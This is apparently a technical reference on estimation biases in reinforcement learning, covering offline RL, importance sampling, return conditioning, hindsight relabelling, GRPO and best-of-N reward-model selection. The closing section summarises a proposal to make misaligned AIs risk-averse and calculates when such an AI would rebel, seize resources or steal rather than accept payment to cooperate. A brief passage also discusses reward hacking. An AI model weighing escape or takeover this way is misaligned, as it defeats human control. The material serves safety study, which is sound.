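Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the lower confidence bound to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm starts with the last decision and works backward. For each action in each state, it estimates the value from the data, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and picks the action with the highest result. That result becomes the state's value for the decision one step earlier. The penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed. It must be large enough to cover, with high probability, the estimation error for every state and action at once.

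They proved that, when the penalties do cover the errors, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path that the best policy would take. For a single decision, this takes three steps:

- The chosen option's true value is at least its lower bound.
- The chosen option has the highest lower bound, so its bound is at least as high as the best option's.
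- The best option's lower bound is at most two penalties below its true value, one for a possible underestimate and one for the subtraction.

The first option's margin is 0.016, so the pessimistic learner can lose at most 0.033 by choosing a different one, no matter how many poorly recorded options there are. A learner that picks the option with the highest average has no such protection from maximization bias, which Jin and colleagues call *spurious correlation*.

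The guarantee is only useful if the data cover the best policy well. If the best option were one of those with four records, the limit would be 2 × 0.82 = 1.64, which rules nothing out because all values lie between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of loss, because the data don't contain the information needed to do so.

The penalties are also hard to calculate for neural networks. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that offline methods that estimate uncertainty had generally not performed well, because the estimates need to be very accurate when the learner can't collect more data.

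### When pessimism is the wrong choice

Suppose we swap the success rates in the first example. The option with 10,000 records now succeeds 30% of the time, and the ten rare ones succeed 50% of the time. The first option's lower bound is 0.28, and a rare option's bound can't exceed 0.18, so the pessimistic learner always makes the wrong choice. A learner that trusts averages almost always picks a better option, because it only needs one of the ten to succeed at least twice in four records. An optimistic learner, which adds the margin, picks a rare option in both versions. These are the average losses:

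| Rule | Well-recorded option is better | Well-recorded option is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.20 | 0 |
| Plain averages | 0.12 | almost 0 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 0.20 |

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied such rules for a single choice among options with a fixed number of records. They first judged each rule by its *minimax* performance, its average loss on the problem where it does worst. No rule can guarantee a worst-case loss much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of records of the least-recorded option. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all come within a logarithmic factor of this limit if the margins are not too large, so this standard gives no reason to prefer pessimism.

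They then proved that no rule can come close to the best possible result on every problem, although good methods for online bandits do so in the long run. For any rule, there are problems where another reasonable rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor.

Pessimism is easier to justify when there are many options. It does well if at least one good option has plenty of records, while optimism requires plenty of records for every option worse than some good one. Xiao and colleagues compared the guarantees for the two rules when chance decides which options are well recorded. With ten options, five of them well recorded, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, one of them well recorded, the proven minimum is only 50%. A guarantee is an upper limit on the loss, but their simulations of actual losses gave similar results. Real data may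 favour pessimism even more, since whoever produced them was probably trying to choose good options.

This doesn't contradict the theorem by Jin and colleagues, because their bound allows a larger loss when the data cover the best policy poorly. Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring each rule's loss against the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. By that standard, pessimism is close to optimal and the other two rules can be far from it. For longer sequences of decisions, *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also predicts that pessimism has no major worst-case advantage over calculating the best policy directly from estimated probabilities.

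Too much caution may also keep a policy close to poor behaviour in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on two simulated robots, using data that mixed expert and random behaviour. CQL's performance fell as the share of random behaviour rose. Excessive caution is one possible reason, but the data also contained a smaller share of expert behaviour to learn from. The paper's own method lets the designer set how far the policy may depart from the data.

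### How importance sampling can favour the worse policy

Before adopting a new policy, an organisation may want to estimate its value from records made under the old one. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. Importance sampling, which corrected the estimates from guided robot tests, also works here. Each recorded run gets a weight equal to the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

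Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill show in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that comparing policies by these unbiased estimates can pick the worse policy more than half the time. They call such a comparison unfair. In their simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives less, say 0.5. The new policy always takes the better action, so its expected return is 1. Suppose the old policy takes that action only 1% of the time, so its expected return is 0.505.

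In 50 records of the old policy, there is a 60.5% chance that the better action never appears. The new policy's estimated value is then zero, so the old policy looks better. If the better action appears once, its weight of 100 makes the estimate 100/50 = 2, which is twice the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but they are skewed and usually too low. It takes 69 records for the new policy to come out ahead more often than not, although a single trial of that policy would have returned 1.

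The problem gets worse quickly as runs get longer. If a run consists of 50 choices between two actions, and only one sequence earns a reward, a policy that chooses at random will produce that sequence on average once in 2⁵⁰ runs. A fair comparison would need nearly 800 trillion recorded runs.

In another example, a learner moves along a row of ten positions. Going left gives a reward of 1 and returns it to the start. Going right gives nothing until the learner reaches the last position, where each further move to the right gives a reward of 10. Over 200 steps, a policy that goes left 99% of the time collects a total reward of about 200, while one that goes right 99% of the time collects about 1,700. When the returns were estimated from 1,000 recorded runs of a policy that picks directions at random, importance sampling gave the left-going policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time.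 A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights to reduce variance, did so about 95% of the time.

The two policies are equally different from the random one, so their weights follow the same distribution. But even the recorded run that most resembles the better policy typically includes more than 70 left moves, each of which sends the learner back to the start. The runs with the highest weights therefore contain almost none of the large rewards, while every run contains the small reward for going left.

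Importance sampling can also favour policies that do well in short runs. Doroudi and colleagues describe a task in which half the runs last two steps and half last 80. One policy earns nearly all its reward in the short runs and has a true value of 1.39, while the other earns it in the long runs and has a true value of 39.6. The median estimates were 0.98 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second, because the weight on a long run is a product of 80 ratios and is usually tiny. Their remedy is to estimate the value separately for each run length and combine the results, which always picked the better policy in this task. When the policy itself affected how long runs lasted, they needed a rougher version, which sometimes picked the worse policy if the two were close in value.

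In these examples, the errors favour the policy whose rewards are common in the data. When there are many new policies to choose from, the errors can instead favour one whose rewards are rare. Suppose the old policy usually takes an action worth 0.5, but takes each of ten other actions 1% of the time. Each of these ten gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 30% and otherwise nothing. There are ten new policies, each of which always takes a different one of these actions. In 50 records, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the rare actions gives a reward. The corresponding policy then has an estimated value of at least 2, although its true value is 0.3.

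An analyst can decline to choose between policies when the data are too weak. Doroudi and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a fair comparison, based on the largest possible weights, the number of records and the difference between the policies' values. The condition is very strict. It would require about 14,400 records in the example where 69 are enough.

Another approach is to choose the policy with the best pessimistic bound. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) tested this with a few candidate policies. With small datasets, choosing by the usual estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the one already in use, while choosing by pessimistic bounds avoided clearly poor policies. Looser bounds led to the best candidate less often. The paper's own bound was tighter, and using it led to the best candidate more often than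 using any other bound, and never to a poor one.

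## Policies that imitate lucky outcomes

Offline methods such as conservative Q-learning estimate what each action is worth. *Return-conditioned learning* instead trains a model to predict which action came next in the records, given the state and the return the run went on to collect. When a user enters a high return, the model outputs the actions that usually came before such returns. The best-known version, the Decision Transformer of 2021, uses the type of neural network behind most language models, though a much simpler network can do as well.

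The method works if actions have predictable results, because repeating the actions of a good run then produces the same return. If results depend partly on chance, some high returns are due to luck, and repeating the actions won't reliably produce them again.

### Asking for a return of 10

Suppose the records contain two actions equally often. The steady action returns 6 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, for an average of 6.4. The gamble returns 10 three times in ten and −10 otherwise, for an average of −4. Bayes' rule gives each action's share of the runs that had a particular return:

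P(action | return) = P(return | action) × b(action) / P(return),

where b(action) is the action's share of all the records. For a return of 10, the top of the fraction is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the gamble and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the steady action. The gamble therefore came before 75% of these returns, and a model that receives a request for 10 gambles 75% of the time. It earns −1.4 on average, while a model that simply copied the records would earn 1.2. A request for 6 would earn 6.4, because only the steady action ever returns 6.

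The 75% prediction is the correct probability that the gamble was taken, given a return of 10, but a good choice depends on the gamble's average return. The seven in ten gambles that lose don't affect this probability, because none of them returned 10.

The learner takes gambles that lose on average even though it knows every probability exactly, so sampling error is not the cause. Sampling error can produce the same behavior, but it shrinks as data accumulate.

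More data can make things worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that always pays 10 with a gamble that has a 1% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose the designer asks the model for the highest return in the records. With 50 records of the gamble, there is a 60.5% chance that none shows the jackpot, and the model then takes the sure 10. With 500 records, the jackpot is over 99% likely to appear, and if it does, the model always gambles and earns 1 on average.

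### Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the Decision Transformer on three tasks that involve chance. In the first, one action always returns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The data came from a policy that chose uniformly at random among the three actions. One of the gambles averages −2.5 but returns 1 half the time, so it accounts for a third of the runs that returned 1. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time and earns (−2.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = −0.17 on average, even with infinite data, although it could get the requested return every time by choosing the sure action.

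The second task is Connect Four against a strong opponent that sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The player can win by playing well to the end, or try to win quickly by stacking four pieces on the right and hoping the opponent doesn't block them. Half of the data came from a near-optimal player and half from one that only stacked pieces on the right. The third task is a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random.

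These are the best average returns each method achieved, where 1 is the maximum. ESPER is the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as no more than 0.2. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million frames than with 5% of them, while ESPER's returns came closer to the requested ones with more data.

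Paster and colleagues point out that most tests of offline learning use Atari games or simulated robots, where little or nothing is random. A method that relies on luck can therefore do well on these tests.

### Labels that leave out luck

Paster and colleagues proved when a model of this kind reliably delivers what the user requests. It does so only if the requested outcome carries no information about how chance events will turn out, beyond what the run so far already reveals. A run's return usually fails this test, but the average return of similar runs can pass it. ESPER therefore relabels the data in three steps:

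1. One network sorts the runs into groups, while a second tries to predict each next state from the run so far and its group. Training pushes the first network toward groups that help to predict the learner's actions but don't help the second network.
2. ESPER calculates the average return of each group.
3. It trains a policy as before, using the group's average in place of the run's own return.

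In the gambling task, winning and losing runs of the same gamble end up in one group. The gamble that sometimes pays 1 is labeled −2.5, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes only the sure action.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and training its two networks against each other can be sensitive to their settings. Yang and colleagues also object that it doesn't allow for random rewards and that it can blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. Their own method learns a short code for the future of each run and removes any information about chance events from it. It then samples many codes, estimates the average return for each and acts on the one with the highest estimate. They proved that the policy earns the return the method predicts if the method makes no estimation errors. With limited data, choosing the highest of many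 estimates could reintroduce maximization bias.

A similar failure occurs in *control as inference*, which also derives actions by assuming a good outcome. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the exact version of this calculation values an action at

reward + τ log E[exp(V/τ)],

where V is the value of the next state and τ is a setting. Apart from the immediate reward, this has the same form as the criterion that designers use to make a learner deliberately risk-seeking. The formula gives too much weight to lucky transitions, as if the learner could influence them. Practical algorithms such as SAC avoid this by keeping the transition probabilities fixed at their true values.

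### When success matches the objective

Imitating successes isn't necessarily a mistake. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the case where every run either succeeds or fails and the objective is the success rate itself. Let Q(a) be the success rate of action a, and V the overall success rate in the records. By Bayes' rule, a policy that imitates the successful runs picks a with probability b(a) × Q(a)/V. For a single decision, its success rate is

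Σ b(a) × Q(a)²/V = V + Var(Q)/V,

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success rates across the recorded actions. A variance can't be negative, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Russo proved that this also holds for sequences of decisions, including those that involve chance.

Yang and colleagues use a two-armed bandit to show how badly the method can do. The better arm wins 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the records, while the worse arm wins 10% of the time and appears in 90%. Each arm accounts for half of the wins, so the imitator picks each half the time and wins 50% of its games, when it could win 90%. But the policy that produced the records won only 18%, so by Russo's standard this is a large improvement.

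When actions succeed at similar rates, the method hardly changes the policy. In Russo's example, two arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, so a policy that tries both equally often succeeds 50% of the time. Imitating its successes raises this to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better arm.

Russo explains this caution by proving that the method finds the largest improvement, to a first approximation, that keeps the new policy within a certain distance of the recorded one. Distance is measured as in conservative Q-learning's penalty, so even a small shift toward rare actions counts as a large distance. This also limits maximization bias. In the earlier example with 10,000 records of one option and four of each of ten others, a rare option with three lucky successes would get less than 0.1% of the new policy's choices.

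Russo traces the gambling failures to a mismatch between the success criterion and the objective. A run that returns 10 counts as a success when someone requests 10, but the objective is a high average. To remove the mismatch, we can rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and label each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. An action's success rate is then its average rescaled return. These are the results for the steady action and the gamble:

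| Runs that count as successes | Share of gambles | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50% | 1.2 |
| Random labels based on the return | 27% | 3.6 |
| Returns above 0 | 23% | 4.0 |
| Returns above 8 | 75% | −1.4 |

A moderate threshold does better here than the random labels because it separates the two actions more sharply, but a high threshold selects the gamble.

Russo found the same pattern with 100 arms. One arm usually pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, with most payoffs near 0 or 1. The best arm exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with 30% for a typical volatile arm, so a threshold of 0.8 strongly favours it. But it exceeds 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the volatile arm, so a threshold of 0.99 makes the policy worse than the one that produced the data.

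This analysis explains why return conditioning fails, but it doesn't justify the usual way of using it, because a user who requests a very high return is still applying the wrong criterion. The random labels are safe but can be nearly useless when returns have a wide range. For example, after rescaling, the action that returns 1 but loses 2,000 once in a thousand times has a success rate of 99.9%, while a sure return of 0.5 has a success rate of 99.975%. If both actions were equally common at first, the imitator would choose the sure return 50.02% of the time. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 would make it choose the dangerous action every time.

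Russo's guarantee also assumes exact probabilities. His one result about policies that learn them imperfectly is most favourable when actions have predictable effects, as when a language model adds words to a text. Repeated rounds of imitation could stall, because nothing makes the learner keep exploring.

### Failed runs stored as successes

A robot rewarded only at its goal may fail for a long time before it has anything to learn from. *Hindsight experience replay* (HER) uses these failures by storing a failed run as if its goal had been a place the robot did reach. This can again hide bad luck. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this a survivorship bias and says the resulting policies tend to "run red lights".

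In one of their examples, a hazard on the shortest path stops the robot 75% of the time. Suppose the robot takes this path to the same goal 100 times. With a common setting, HER keeps the original goal for one run in nine and otherwise substitutes a place that the robot reached. Assume for simplicity that this is always the place where the run ended. About 11 runs then keep the original goal, and about 22 others are given the same goal as their substitute because they reached it. Of these 33 runs, 25 succeeded, so the path seems to work 75% of the time, although its true success rate is 25%. HER counts most of the runs that the hazard stopped as successes at reaching the hazard.

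In the actual test, HER learned to take the short, dangerous path, while ordinary Q-learning took a longer one without risk and earned more.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that HER overestimates an action that moves the learner to a random place and leaves it stuck there. Wherever the learner lands, HER treats the jump as a good way to get there. They also proved that HER is unbiased if nothing in the environment is random, which helps explain its success in many robot simulations. Return conditioning, too, gives actions undue credit for lucky outcomes only when the environment is random.

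Schramm and colleagues correct the bias with importance sampling. Their method, USHER, learns how likely the robot is to reach each goal. For each relabelled step, it divides the chance of success before the step by the chance after it, and uses the result to weight the step. In the example, the chance of success is 25% before the hazard and close to 100% once the robot has passed it, so a successful crossing gets a weight of about 0.25. Weights can't restore the failures that relabelling left out, so USHER also pairs some steps with goals drawn at random.

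A policy trained with USHER waited at a red light that a policy trained with HER ran. When a simulated robot threw a ball in changeable wind, it succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. A physical robot reached six of ten goals with USHER and four with HER, a difference that could easily be chance. The two methods did equally well in tasks without randomness. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER, and its proof assumes that no relevant information is hidden from the learner.

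Relabelling can also cause harm even when luck plays no part, if the learner imitates the relabelled runs instead of estimating values from them. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that such imitation amounts to averaging the policies for all the goals and then improving the average separately for each goal. The result is at least as good as the average but can be worse than the policy the learner already had for a particular goal. In one of the paper's examples, returns fell by 13%, and more data would not have helped. Russo's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares the new policy only with the mixture that produced the data.

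Eysenbach and colleagues undo the averaging by also learning the average policy and dividing by it. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement was only 3%. It rose to 149% when they made some actions much more common than others in the data, and to 62% when they did the same with goals. They also tried treating some outcomes as failures, instead of counting every outcome as a success at something, which helped when there was plenty of data but did harm when there was little.

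## Language models trained on small groups of answers

Companies train language models to reason by having them answer the same question several times. For example, the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then makes the model more likely to write the answers with higher rewards. Each answer is a complete run with a single reward at the end, so its return equals that reward.

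To decide how strongly to reinforce an answer, the program needs to know how well the model usually does on that question. PPO and similar methods train a critic to estimate this. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without a critic and uses the average reward of the group. Its estimate of an answer's advantage is

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

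If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Eight answers are a small sample, so both the average and the standard deviation can be far from their true values.

### A bias that cancels out

Let us leave the division aside at first. The group average is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of the model's success rate on the question, so it is unbiased. But if all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, showed that the estimate is biased among the remaining, mixed groups. If the success rate is p and the group has G answers, the group average in mixed groups has a mean of

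(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and its answers are sampled in groups of eight. In 43% of groups, all eight answers are wrong and the group average is zero. Leaving those groups out raises the mean of the group averages from 10% to 17.6%. For a question with a 90% success rate, leaving out the groups with eight correct answers lowers the mean from 90% to 82.4%.

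Measured against the true success rate of 10%, a right answer should have an advantage of 0.90. In mixed groups it gets only 0.79 on average, and Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives right answers to hard questions too little credit. The shortfall arises because a right answer is itself one of the eight in the group average, not because the baseline is 17.6%. On average, its group therefore has a success rate of (1 + 7 × 0.1)/8 = 0.2125, which leaves an advantage of 0.7875, or 7/8 of 0.90. Excluding unmixed groups hardly matters here, because a group with a right answer is unmixed only if the other seven are right too, which happens once in ten million times.

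| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage given the true success rate | +0.900 | −0.100 |
| Average estimate in mixed groups | +0.788 | −0.168 |
| Average estimate in all groups | +0.788 | −0.088 |

The constant factor of 7/8 therefore explains almost all of the gap for right answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that subtracting the average of a group of G answers always gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the average of the other answers, which is unbiased. *Le Critique* (2026) derives the same factor. The factor is the same for every answer to every question, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

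On this hard question, selecting mixed groups affects only the wrong answers. They get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in the other groups. Averaged over all groups, the penalty is 0.0875, again 7/8 of the correct amount. The bias within mixed groups therefore doesn't push the model in the wrong direction on average.

Yang and colleagues tested for the bias on real questions. They took 50 questions from a standard dataset that a model had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts, and sampled 128 more answers to each. If one in eight overestimated the model's true success rate, fewer than 16 of the 128 answers should have been right. Fewer than 16 were right for 24 of the 50 questions, about as many as we would expect without any bias. In a second dataset, fewer than 16 were right for 15 of 50 questions.

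The proposed remedy, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. On questions harder than that, it increases the credit for right answers and reduces the penalty for wrong ones, and on easier questions it does the opposite. It raised a small model's average score on five maths tests from 46.5 to 48.7, while doubling the group size to 16 raised it only to 47.0. Most of the gain was on hard questions, but more than half of the total gain appeared only after the researchers also multiplied every advantage by 1.3, which doesn't change the balance between questions. Giving more weight to rare successes may improve training whether or not the original estimates were biased.

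### Groups that teach nothing

Bay and Yearick call a group silent if all its answers get the same reward. This happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the problem and G is the number of answers in the group. They applied the formula to about 216,000 maths problems, using success rates from 64 attempts at each by a small language model. With groups of eight, 44% would be silent, and with groups of 64, 17% still would be. The model solved 7% of the problems on every attempt and 4% on none, so no group size would have helped with these.

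DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since these produce no update, and samples other groups to replace them. For any one question, this makes the average update larger without changing its direction. At a 10% success rate, 57% of groups of eight contain both correct and wrong answers, so the average update from these groups is about 1.8 times (1/0.57) as large as the average over all groups.

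Silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, make rare failures hard to learn from. If an answer fails 1% of the time, 0.99⁸ = 92% of groups of eight contain no failure. This doesn't show that small groups teach models to take risks. Suppose a coding model has a shortcut that works 99% of the time, and that its other solutions work too. The 92% of groups with no failure are then silent, so they don't reinforce the shortcut, and the other 8% discourage it. In 1,000 groups in which every answer uses the shortcut, about 80 answers will fail.

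If the shortcut also earns more than the alternatives when it works, most groups do reinforce it. Its occasional failures then make it less likely in proportion to the loss, and on average the update is correct. Small groups make the updates noisy, so a stretch without failures can move the model toward the shortcut for a while, but the model then uses it more often and its failures turn up sooner. Failures that are very rare or that the checker misses are more worrying. If a failure occurs once in a million answers, a whole training run may miss it, as may an ordinary test of a finished policy. If the checker doesn't detect a failure, taking more samples won't help.

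### Dividing by the standard deviation

When rewards are only right or wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes rare failures count for more. In a group of eight answers with one failure, the wrong answer's advantage is −0.875 without the division and about −2.65 with it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, an answer's advantage depends only on how many answers in its group were right and wrong.

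Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards shifts effort toward very hard and very easy questions. Bay and Yearick show that, in large groups, an improvement on a question with a success rate of 5% or 95% counts 2.3 times as much as an equal improvement at 50%. In their simulation of training on 6,000 questions with groups of eight answers, the success rate on the hardest quarter of questions reached 99% with the division and 88% without it.

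If rewards differ in size, however, the division can hide how bad a disaster is. Take the earlier action that pays 1 but loses 2,000 once in a thousand times, and the safe alternative that always pays 0.5. Say that a model picks each of them four times in a group of eight. The table adds up the advantages of the four risky answers, so a positive number makes the risky action more likely:

| Group | Share of such groups | Without division | With division |
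|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 99.6% | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| One disaster | 0.4% | −999.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | | −3.0 | +4.0 |

Without the division, the rare disaster outweighs the small gains, and on average the model learns to play safe. The division keeps the advantage of one bad result among eight from falling below −2.65, whether the loss is 2 or 2,000. The model therefore learns to take the risky action even though that action loses about 1 on average, and sampling more groups of the same size won't correct this.

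The cause is sampling error in the standard deviation. A group without a disaster has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so dividing by it magnifies the small gain from the risky action. Large enough groups would all contain about the same share of disasters and have about the same standard deviation, so the division would only rescale the updates. In this example, each group would need around 10,000 answers.

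Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a bias of this kind in practice. They trained models to predict the probability of a chance event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so an honest forecast has the highest average reward. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the answers in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event happens, the 90% answers earn 0.25 more than the 70% answers. If it doesn't, they earn 1.10 less. On average they earn 0.15 less (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15), so the honest answer is better.

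After the division, the better half of the group always gets +1 and the worse half gets −1. The 90% answers are the better half 70% of the time, so their average advantage is +0.4 and the model becomes overconfident. Larger groups would not help, because all answers in a group concern the same event.

In a simulation, GRPO ended up giving every event the lowest or highest probability allowed, 1% or 99%. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a language model to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 with a version that did not divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. PPO and a method that compares each answer with the rest of its group did about as well as GRPO without the division. All four methods predicted the more likely outcome about equally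 often, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with GRPO, leaves out the division for this reason.

An overconfident forecast counts as a risky policy here because it usually earns slightly more but occasionally loses a lot. But the division doesn't always favour risk. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that got a small extra reward for accurately predicting what would happen next. When every attempt at the task failed, the attempts in the group differed only in this small reward, and the division scaled that difference up to full size. The agents then settled into situations that were easy to predict.

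### Right answers that the group misses

A small group can also miss a rare kind of right answer. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group is mixed, so that the model learns from it, but does not include such an answer. If p is the overall success rate and τ is the probability of the rare kind, the chance for a group of G is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G.

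With p at 50% and τ at 5%, this happens in 45% of groups of two, 71% of groups of four, 66% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 32. Very small groups often give no learning signal, and large ones usually include the rare answer. With mid-sized groups, the model often learns from groups whose correct answers are all common ones. Those answers become more probable, and the rare right answer can become less probable even though nothing was wrong with it. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the rare answer can lose probability without first having an unlucky result.

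Plyusov and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying a group's advantages by (1 − share of right answers)^γ, where γ sets the strength of the correction, so groups with mostly right answers count for less. With groups of eight, a model trained this way solved 70.3% of maths problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.1% without the correction.

This protection for rare successes also weakens the penalty for rare failures. With γ = 1, a single wrong answer among eight gets an advantage of −2.65/8 = −0.33. HA-DW increases the penalty for a rare mistake on an easy question, so the two remedies would have opposite effects on a shortcut that occasionally fails.

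### Picking the best-scored answer

For the many tasks that have no automatic checker, developers use a *reward model*, a neural network that has learned to score answers, often from human ratings. The simplest way to use one is *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The winning score tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

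If the answers' true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores add independent errors with the same distribution, the best score among 100 answers averages 3.5, while the true quality of that answer averages 1.8. The score overstates the answer's quality, but picking the highest-scoring answer still improves quality on average, and picking from more answers would improve it further.

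Rare, very large errors change this. Say the scores are otherwise exact, but the reward model gives the maximum score to one answer in a thousand, whatever its quality:

| Answers | Chance that the top score is an error | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Beyond some point, generating more answers makes the chosen answer worse, because the extra answers mostly add chances for a large error in the reward model's scores. With 10,000 answers, the chosen one is no better than one picked at random. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, even when the language model isn't trying to fool the reward model. Errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can have the same effect. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of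 such errors by Kwa and colleagues, and earlier evidence that optimizing a reward model's score can lower the quality that people care about.

Choosing the highest-scored answer can fail even without heavy-tailed errors if wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes selection by comparing the highest score among right answers with the highest among wrong ones. For example, suppose half of all answers are right and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Choosing the better-scored of two answers raises the success rate from 50% to 59%. But a wrong answer is 17 times as likely as a right one to score above 4, so with very many candidates the highest-scored answer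 is nearly always wrong. The paper also derives a warning sign, based on the scores alone, for when to stop generating answers.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score, as in offline learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, for a simplified model with normally distributed answers, that the right penalty does strictly better than ordinary best-of-N. It also shows that generating more answers helps little. Even with perfect scores, the best of N answers is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average, and going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises it only from 2.5 standard deviations to 3.9.

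In the faulty reward model example, a penalty that caught every faulty score would raise the average quality with 1,000 answers from 1.19 to about 3.24. But a penalty based on disagreement among several reward models would miss any errors they share, just as TD3 misses errors shared by its two critics. According to *Whether or Where?*, a newer method called Best-of-Tails estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and sets its level of pessimism based on that estimate.

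Training on a reward model's scores repeats the selection many times, and here too one extreme error can distort the training signal for a whole group of answers. If seven answers score from 1 to 7, GRPO gives the best of them an advantage of +1.5. Adding an eighth answer with a mistaken score of 100 raises the group average to 16. The answer that scored 7 now has an advantage of −0.28, so training makes it less likely. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) identifies such outliers as a source of unstable training.

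### Training AIs to be risk-averse

So far, risky or cautious behaviour has mostly been a side effect of how the learner estimates values. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose making AIs cautious on purpose. They worry about *misaligned* AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend and might try to escape human control. If such an AI cares only about average results, it will prefer even a modest chance of seizing vast resources to any payment people could offer for its cooperation.

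They suggest training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before. As an ideal, they recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets its risk aversion. It leads to the same choices as the risk-sensitive criterion from the start of this reference, with β = −α. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

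Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Spread over time, this is about 10 cents a day. With the same probabilities, a risk-neutral AI would demand about 98% of whatever it could seize.

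The AI can also be too risk-averse, in which case it might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01 it still prefers to cooperate, but an AI about seven times as risk-averse would steal. Much less risk aversion could also be enough. With α at one millionth, it would require a payment of about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for a very capable AI.

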